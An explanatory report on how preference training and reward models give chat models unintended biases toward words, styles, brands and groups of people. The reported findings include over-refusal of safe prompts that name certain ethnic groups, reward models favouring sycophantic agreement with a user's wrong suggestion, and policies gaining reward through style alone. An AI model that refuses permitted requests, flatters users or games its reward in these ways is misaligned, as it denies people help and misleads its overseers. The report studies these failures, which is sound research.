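# How training on human preferences gives language models unexplained biases against words and groups

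## Training on human preferences, and what it means for a bias to come from it

In preference training, one stage of making chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, the developer adjusts a language model that can already write, using data on which of two answers people prefer. This works well for setting a model's tone and teaching it to refuse harmful requests, but it can also create biases that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case, in which the company's models developed a habit of using goblin and gremlin metaphors because staff had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors. A bias for or against a group of people can arise in the same way, and people may notice it only when they compare many answers.

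### From base model to deployed model

Developers start with a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. When given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, since either could follow on a web page. Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model after this initial training.

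Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. Later developers followed the approach in OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the developer samples several answers to one prompt from the fine-tuned model, and raters mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so each ranking gave OpenAI between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which leaves considerable room for taste and error. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an answer can win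 just by being better than the alternatives shown, even if all of them are wrong. Some raters also grade how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but training normally reduces this to a win or loss, and it does not use the rater's reasons.

AI judges now often replace the human raters. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, Lambert says that AI feedback became the default after some early debate, partly because it is cheaper. He estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI preference less than a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI data are consistent but systematically biased. For example, language models acting as judges tend to favour their own text. Leading laboratories still pay for human comparisons, but when a judge model supplies the labels, the preferences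 learned in training come partly from that model.

### The reward model and the objective

Most developers do not train the language model on the pairs directly. They first fit a reward model, which is typically a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write that number as r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

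P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88% of the time. As Lambert notes, only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

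To find the scores, the developer minimises the average of this loss over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores the two answers equally. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and rises to 1.31 when it trails by one point. Training therefore raises the score for any property that helps predict which answer the rater preferred, whether or not the raters cared about that property.

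Optimisation follows. The language model in training now goes by the name of policy, written π, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions. In this setting the action is a whole answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The developer adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the starting model would rarely give. The weight β sets how heavily that shift is penalised. In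 *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Typical values of β are small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. At 0.05, if a policy has doubled the probability of an answer, the penalty each time it gives that answer is 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035 of a reward point. The objective has an exact solution, in which small differences in reward can produce large differences in behaviour.

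Three algorithms recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them, and makes their tokens more likely if the outcome was better than a second network, the value function, predicted, and less likely if it was worse. It clips each update to limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, even if the whole group scored badly.

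Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the stored pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the policy has the order most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective by treating β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) as the reward, so it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

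Developers now repeat and rearrange these steps. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training. Several developers train separate specialist models (nine for Moonshot's Kimi K3) and then teach one final model to match their outputs. Many developers Lambert surveys have turned off the KL penalty for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. Users get the last checkpoint, usually with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation. The system prompt can add leanings without changing the model.

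### Imported, inherited and intended leanings

In this report, "imported bias" means a systematic leaning that nobody specified and that the model did not have before preference training introduced it. The term is not established in the research literature. "Systematic" means that the leaning appears across many prompts, not just in an occasional bad answer.

An inherited bias, by contrast, was already present in the base model and survived later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They built reward models on two base-model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference pairs and training settings. They then scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the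 Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The preference pairs cannot explain this difference because they were identical, and the researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. Training on more preference pairs narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and with roughly 100,000 pairs it largely disappeared, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

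That experiment uses the same preferences with different base models. Testing whether a bias is imported from the preference data requires keeping the base model fixed and varying that data instead.

Both kinds of bias can also occur in a single pipeline. Some teams use a ready-made reward model instead of collecting data, and that reward model may descend from a different base model than their policy does. A bias that the reward model inherited would then reach the policy through preference training, so it would count as imported for the policy. A base model may also be slightly biased against a group and the finished chat model much more so, in which case only the increase can count as imported.

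Developers put other leanings in on purpose. A chat model that refuses to write slurs treats some words far worse than others, and its makers want it to. The InstructGPT labelers, for instance, recorded whether an answer denigrated a protected class, and OpenAI's instructions told them to take biased or toxic language into account. Intended and unintended biases are harder to separate when such a policy also affects words it was not meant to cover. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models as a possible answer to a question. Slurs scored near the bottom, but the researchers also found low scores for ordinary references to Jews, Black people and homosexuals. They suggest that these may be a side effect of harmlessness training, the part of preference training that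 discourages offensive answers. If so, the developers intended the low scores for slurs but not those for the groups' names, even though the same comparisons may have produced both. Hostile text in the pretraining data could also have contributed.

A leaning is "unexplained" if it meets two further conditions. The developer did not ask for it in the instructions to raters, the example answers or the system prompt, and the model does not mention it when explaining its answer. For example, a hiring assistant might rank an applicant low and cite limited experience, when it would have ranked the same application higher under another name. If nobody asked for that, the leaning is unexplained. It may still have an ordinary cause that an investigator with access to the training data could find.

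### What the bias was absent from

Calling a bias imported means claiming that it was missing earlier. It could have been missing from the pretraining text, the base model's outputs, or the checkpoint at which preference training began, and a bias can be absent from one of these but present in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hiring assistant recommends 50% of applicants under one set of names and 40% of the same applicants under another.

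The most direct comparison is with the checkpoint just before preference training. A researcher gives it the same applications, in the same format and with the same sampling settings. Preference training caused the ten-point gap if this checkpoint recommends both sets of names equally often, but not if the gap is already there.

Two current practices complicate this comparison. When training runs in many rounds, the researcher has to repeat the comparison for each one. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also increasingly come from other chat models. Lambert reports that the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe began with about a million examples, most of them synthetic, from sources that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Those models had already been through preference training. A bias that GPT-4o acquired from it could therefore enter a new model during SFT, and a comparison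 that starts at the SFT checkpoint would miss it.

Comparing the finished model with the base model catches leanings of that sort, but it mixes two causes, because a gap between the two may come from the example answers or from the preferences. The measurement is also harder, because a base model does not reliably answer questions. When OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, it also tested GPT-3 with a prefix that made it more likely to follow instructions, and two of the researchers held a competition to find the best prefix. A different prefix might well change the size of a bias. In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to 82 chosen nouns. This method works for single words but is hard to apply to a hiring recommendation.

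The pretraining text has to be examined differently, because it can't be prompted for recommendations. A researcher with access to it can count how often each group's names appear near praise or blame, but the counts don't establish what the model learned, because a network can combine passages into a bias that none of them states. Text on this scale will also contain some instance of nearly any prejudice, so the claim that a prejudice is absent from it is seldom literally true and very hard to prove. If a prejudice is in the text but appears in the model's answers only after preference training rewards it, the bias is still imported under the definition above, because the starting model did not show it.

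## Biases in the comparisons: raters, instructions and rejected answers

A bias can enter a preference pair through the prompt, the two answers or the rater's choice between them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out that raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the two answers. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, the data contain no preference about formality, even if the raters care strongly about it.

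How the answers in a comparison differ depends on how the developer produces them. The replies in the PRISM dataset come from 21 models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Those in another dataset, Community Alignment, come from a single model asked for four replies with diverse values, and they differ more in what they recommend. Raters for both datasets had the same instructions for starting conversations, but they could pass on different biases because they compared different kinds of answers.

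### A slight preference for certain words

Chat models overuse words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" in scientific prose. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have twice tested whether raters' preferences cause this. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they identified 21 words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. The increases had no obvious explanation, and ChatGPT-3.5 used all 21 words more than human authors did. The words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the pretraining text is an unlikely source of the overuse.

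The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. In the 607 ratings left after exclusions, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). It seems to come from abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, which participants rated lower, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. They had no clear preference among the rest. The design may also have biased the results against the words, because ChatGPT had to fit them into abstracts where they did not always belong.

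Juzek and Ward (2025) changed the method in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small Meta model. Only Instruct had been through post-training, which included DPO. Each version received the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and wrote continuations. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for Base, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times against 4.3. Base used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words, so the exact ratio means little, but Instruct used it around a hundred times. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base did, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did.

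This comparison covers all of post-training, so the words could also have come from the example answers. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence linking the other steps to overused words.

For the second part of the study, a rating experiment, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions of the wrong length and those that contained the 21 words from their first study, which participants might recognise. They scored the rest by how many words from the Llama comparison each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. They then took the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire.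 In the 4,039 ratings they kept, participants chose the version with the higher word score 52.4% of the time.

This result is statistically significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats all the ratings as independent, and each participant gave up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report that its estimate, again 52.4%, differs significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The evidence for a general preference is therefore weaker than the chi-square p-value suggests.

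Juzek and Ward also excluded 187 of their 400 participants, 158 for failing attention checks and 18 for answering too fast. Such exclusions are common in online studies, but hurried raters may be the most likely to judge a text by its vocabulary, and commercial preference data may well include their choices.

"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, fits the explanation worst. Participants chose the richer text only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. Raters who worked before such words became notorious may have liked them better. Even a 52.4% preference could matter, because optimisation can turn a small, consistent advantage into a large change in behaviour.

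### Who the raters are

Juzek and Ward could not establish why participants might like these words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat models appeared. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially frequent, although some commentators suggested that "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian English.

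A rater's preference, whatever its source, has more influence when the pool of raters is small or uniform. Averaging thousands of ratings from InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors would remove individual mistakes but not a preference most contractors shared.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

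The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven different starting models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings scored about three and a half points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The ratings affected only the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. People in the same group also disagreed with one another a good deal.

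How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous cases. Averaging lowered it by 0.229, even though it leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does. A majority vote apparently discards information about how strongly the minority objected.

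The answers in that study were often offensive, which gives groups a reason to disagree. A small, informal experiment tested whether raters also influence a model through everyday conversation. It used DPO to train four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 pairs of answers from raters in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), and left out conversations about politics or values. The American copy then used slightly more colons and the British copy more question marks, but a classifier could hardly tell their answers apart (53% correct, where guessing gives 50%). On survey questions about subjects such as religion and the environment, no copy reliably matched opinions in its own raters' country better than those in the other countries. The model and the datasets may have been too small to pick up more of the raters' preferences. The raters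 had also held different conversations, so even the differences in punctuation may reflect the subjects they discussed more than the answers they chose.

### What raters are told to look for

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models, shows how vague instructions can lead crowdworkers to submit both serious and trivial prompts. For the harmless part, workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked which of two replies was more harmful. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to collect more varied material. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), found that some workers had asked about violent crimes, while others had asked what one would write in alphabet soup. The dataset does not record that the questions about violent crimes are more serious.

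The auditors also classified a sample of about 4,200 conversations in which workers had judged the final reply less harmful than the alternative. Only 11.8% of these replies did what the dataset's makers wanted, which was to decline for safety reasons or explain what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers preferred them only because the alternative was worse. It is sensible for a worker to choose a nonsensical reply over an abusive one, but training on that choice rewards the model for producing nonsense.

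*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also lists vague criteria as a common failure, because raters can share the same values and still disagree about what "harmless" means. It lists forced choices too, since a rater who is unsure still has to record a preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) removed that constraint by asking 20 participants to judge separately whether each of three answers was acceptable. Participants accepted an answer in 625 of 963 judgements. If they had had to pick one winner from each set of three, at least 304 of those acceptable answers would have gone into the data as losers, along with whatever words and subjects they contained.

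### Which topics end up among the rejected answers

If one subject keeps appearing in rejected answers, a model can learn to avoid it. Movva and colleagues searched seven widely used datasets for such patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two embeddings into a few recognisable features. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

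In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The raters may have objected to sustainability itself or only to getting eco-friendly suggestions they had not asked for, and the labels would look the same in either case.

The datasets also contradict one another. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, while in the Helpful and Harmless data, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two, as many do, trains on conflicting preferences. These estimates are correlations. The features also capture only about two-thirds of what a full reward model can predict beyond chance, so the method missed other patterns in the datasets.

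The most direct evidence about groups of people comes from Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which counted how often 50 identity terms appeared in the prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpful part. These counts cover only prompts, so they don't show whether the terms are more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones. Even if they aren't, the imbalance could matter, because in the harmless part an apology or a failure to answer is often preferred to the alternative. A model could learn to respond that way whenever a prompt mentions Muslims.

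To test this, the auditors trained three older models with little or no previous safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They made three versions of each, one trained on the helpful part alone, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered copy without any prompt that contained an identity term. They trained each version with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO. They then gave the models prompts about discrimination that differed only in the group named. The GPT-2 version trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Training on the filtered copy lowered refusals for almost every term.

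The base model stayed the same while the data changed, so this is good evidence that the dataset contributed to the refusals. The identity terms may not be the only reason, however. Removing those prompts also removed safety data, and the GPT-2 version's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 61% to 49%, so part of the improvement may come from weaker safety training. On a broader set of safe prompts, filtering reduced refusals for GPT-2 (from 34% to 23%) and OPT (from 26% to 21%) but not for Pythia (16% and 17%). The auditors also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can appear in confused answers too.

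### The state raters are in

The same person may judge differently after hours of distressing work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, could push many raters' choices in the same direction. Suppose a rater prefers the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time in ordinary conditions, that strain raises this by 15 points, and that a fifth of all ratings come from raters under strain. The share of ratings that favour the comforting answer is then:

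0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would measure the extra three points more precisely but would not remove them. Precision would also improve less than it would with the same number of independent raters, because people who share an employer, a schedule and the same material tend to judge alike. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so their ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

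These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any rater's state. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. They predict that raters will increasingly favour unconditionally reassuring answers as they see more distressing material, but testing this requires records that only the companies hold. Their planned pilot study on public checkpoints of Tülu 3 would check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it could not show that strain on raters caused any difference between models.

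*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports something like fatigue in a simpler task, in which three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two, most consistently for two of the annotators, while agreement fell. This supports the idea that raters' habits drift as they work. It does not support the particular drift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict, because raters can repeat labels more often without favouring one kind of answer.

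Juzek and Ward suspect that rushed raters favour words such as "intricate" because treating them as a sign of quality is quicker than following the argument. Their experiments were poorly suited to testing this because they paid raters about $15 an hour and excluded ratings made too quickly.

### When the rater is another model

When language models do the rating, their preferences may spread without leaving an obvious trace in the data. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, studied brand recommendations. When asked to name a running-shoe brand, chat models usually answer Nike, but when asked to recommend some and pick one, they tend to choose Brooks. Parikh looked for the source of such switches in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, whose developers publish the training data and a checkpoint from each stage.

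Parikh gave each checkpoint a short list of brands and measured how strongly it favoured the brand that chat models usually pick from a list over the one they usually name. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the picked brand's share rose by 24 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tülu 3 8B. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo 3 comparisons for requests for advice in the relevant categories, only three preferred answers and one rejected answer named the picked brand first.

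Parikh suspects that the biases come from the models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3, and DPO moved Tülu 3's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). The evidence has gaps. Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, and when OLMo 3 7B wrote out its picks freely, they changed during reinforcement learning and not during DPO. The search could also have missed indirect associations elsewhere in the data. If Parikh is right, counting how often a name appears in preferred and rejected answers will miss some biases, because the judge's general preferences can change how a model treats names that rarely appear in the comparisons.

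## How a reward model learns to score things other than quality

A preference pair records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model must therefore infer what raters wanted from patterns across many pairs, and that it can infer the wrong thing. In mathematics, checking whether an answer is correct takes work, so a reward model may learn to reward detail instead of correctness. Detail is then a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with preference in the data but isn't what the raters wanted. A mention of a group of people can become a spurious feature in the same way.

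### Fitting scores to differences between answers

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Suppose that each answer has features f₁, f₂ and so on, such as its length, or a 1 if it mentions a group and a 0 if it doesn't. If the score is a weighted sum of these features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

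P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(w₁ · Δf₁ + w₂ · Δf₂ + …)

Δf₁ is the difference between the two answers on the first feature, and w₁ is the weight that training must find. The last layer of a real reward model does this calculation. The rest of the network computes the features, which are numbers, from the text, and training adjusts these features as well.

Each pair of answers changes a feature's weight in proportion to (1 − p) · Δf, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual result and Δf is the winner's feature value minus the loser's. If both answers have the same value for a feature, the pair doesn't change that feature's weight, because Δf is zero. Training converges when the predicted wins for each feature match the actual wins. If the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and answers with that feature win a share q of their comparisons against answers without it, the weight converges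 to ln(q / (1 − q)).

### A worked example

In an invented example, raters dislike hostility but don't care whether an answer mentions a certain group. They compare 1,000 pairs of answers in which exactly one answer mentions the group and the two are otherwise equally good on average. In 700 pairs the mention is hostile, and the answer containing it wins 5% of the time, or 35 times. In the other 300 the mention is neutral, and the answer containing it wins half the time, or 150 times.

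A reward model that can detect only the mention finds that such answers won 185 times out of 1,000, or 18.5%. It learns this weight:

ln(0.185 / 0.815) = −1.48

The model now takes 1.48 points off every answer that mentions the group. It predicts that an answer with a neutral mention will lose 81.5% of the time to an equally good answer without one, although the raters had no preference between the two. It also penalises hostile mentions too little, since their 5% win rate corresponds to a penalty of 2.94 points.

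A model that detects hostility perfectly learns −2.94 for hostile mentions and zero for neutral ones. Real models probably fall in between, because slurs are easier to recognise than insinuations. If a model recognises 80% of the hostile mentions and never mistakes a neutral one for hostile, it can't distinguish the 140 hostile mentions it misses from the 300 neutral ones. These 440 answers won 157 times, or 35.7%, so the model takes 0.59 points off each of them. The harder it is to recognise what raters object to, the more of the penalty falls on harmless answers that share a visible feature with the bad ones. This mechanism could explain the low scores that some reward models give to ordinary names for groups, although other causes are possible.

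More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. With 100,000 in the same proportions, the model that detects only the mention would still learn −1.48. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make the same point about DPO, which uses the same logistic loss. They trace reliance on spurious features to two properties of the data that don't depend on its size. The spurious feature may be more common in losing answers, and it may tend to occur with the feature that raters care about. Both are true in the example, but they don't make the error inevitable, since the model that detects all the hostility learns the right weights from the same pairs.

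### Data that would break the link

Moya and colleagues recommend adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, with the winner assigned at random. In the example, a tie would pair an answer that mentions the group neutrally with an equally good one that doesn't. Adding 1,000 ties to the original pairs changes the weights as follows.

| What the reward model can detect | Score for a neutral mention | Score after adding 1,000 ties |
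|---|---|---|
| Only the mention | −1.48 | −0.65 |
| The mention and 80% of the hostility | −0.59 | −0.18 |
| The mention and 95% of the hostility | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| The mention and all of the hostility | 0 | 0 |

Ties shrink the unwanted penalty but don't remove it. Pairs in which both answers mention the group and only one is hostile would also help, because the model could predict the winner only by learning to recognise hostility. Deleting every pair that mentions the group would stop the model from linking the mention to low scores, but it would also discard the examples of hostility. Chehbouni and colleagues had a similar problem when they filtered identity terms out of the Helpful and Harmless dataset and lost some of its safety training.

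A tie changes the model more when the model scores the two answers further apart. Moya and colleagues show that the effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two scores, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores the answers equally. A developer can therefore score a large pool of ties and train only on those with the widest gaps. The researchers tested this on a small Llama model that recommended one of two hotels. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time when trained with 500 ties chosen by score gap, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In a second task, where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

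The researchers had created the misleading features themselves, so they knew what to vary. Developers who don't suspect a bias against a group have no reason to build ties for it. If they do suspect one, they would have to write pairs in which naming the group makes the answer neither better nor worse, which is difficult when the group is relevant to the question.

### Measuring what a reward model rewards

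Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measure how many points a reward model gives for a particular feature, which they call the feature imprint. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in the Helpful and Harmless dataset for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17, which included eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted a linear regression:

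score = α + β₁ · (feature 1) + β₂ · (feature 2) + … + error

The constant α differs from prompt to prompt, so the regression compares answers to the same prompt. Each β is a feature imprint, the number of points an answer gains from having that feature when the other listed features stay the same.

Two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had the same architecture and shared three training datasets, but only one had also trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without that dataset and 2.09 in the model with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without it and 0.81 with it. The added data apparently taught the intended value and weakened, but did not remove, a preference for style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.81 points gives an eloquent answer a 69% chance of beating a plainer one that is otherwise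 the same.

The model trained on Helpful and Harmless still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. The raters' choices may partly explain this. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, its labels matched the raters' choices in 86% of the pairs where both reward models had ranked the answers as the raters did, but in only 34% of the pairs where both had ranked them the other way.

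As the worked example illustrates, feature imprints can also be misleading if the researchers leave a feature off their list. The regression can assign the missing feature's effect to a listed feature that tends to occur with it. A regression that included mentions of a group but not hostility would show a penalty for the mention, even if the reward model penalised only hostility.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduce this problem by changing one feature of an answer at a time. They used GPT-4o to exaggerate an answer's length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that it had rewritten both versions in each pair. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs made for each feature. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data from the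 company Skywork, scored the same pairs. On average, a reward model disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked.

The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. Answers with list formatting won 65.5% of the time against answers without it, and answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. Taken alone, these rates would produce weights of 0.64 and 0.18. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

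Some of that difference may come from their method of counting, which recorded which version scored higher but not by how much. A model that had learned a weight of exactly 0.18 for jargon would score the jargon-heavy version higher every time if the two versions were otherwise identical. The counts therefore show that the models often favoured a version that people did not, but they don't establish that the models exaggerated the strength of the preference. Even a small score advantage, though, rewards the language model in training for using more jargon.

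To correct this, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the new pairs made them favour the features too little. The added feature is always in the rejected answer, so the model learns to penalise it. That would be the wrong remedy for mentions of a group, which should have a weight of zero, so ties would suit them better.

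### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers have known about some of these biases for years, but newer reward models still have them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), along with an older one from OpenAssistant.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by pairing an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem with either a concise correct answer or a padded version of it. The OpenAssistant model scored the concise correct answer above the incorrect one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and the padded one 83.7% of the time. The recent models had the opposite bias. Ai2's model favored the concise correct answer 81.2% of the time but the padded one only 56.2% of the time. The makers of the recent models had selected training data to avoid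 rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the makers overcorrected.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models chose it over an incorrect answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The older model also favoured whichever option came last in the question, while the others tended to favour the first over the last.

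To test for sycophancy, the researchers took only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave their highest score to an answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Their scores also depended slightly on which language model's writing an answer resembled. The researchers measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model's writing, compared with that of nine others. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. A policy that happens to write in a style its reward model favours can earn extra reward without giving better answers.

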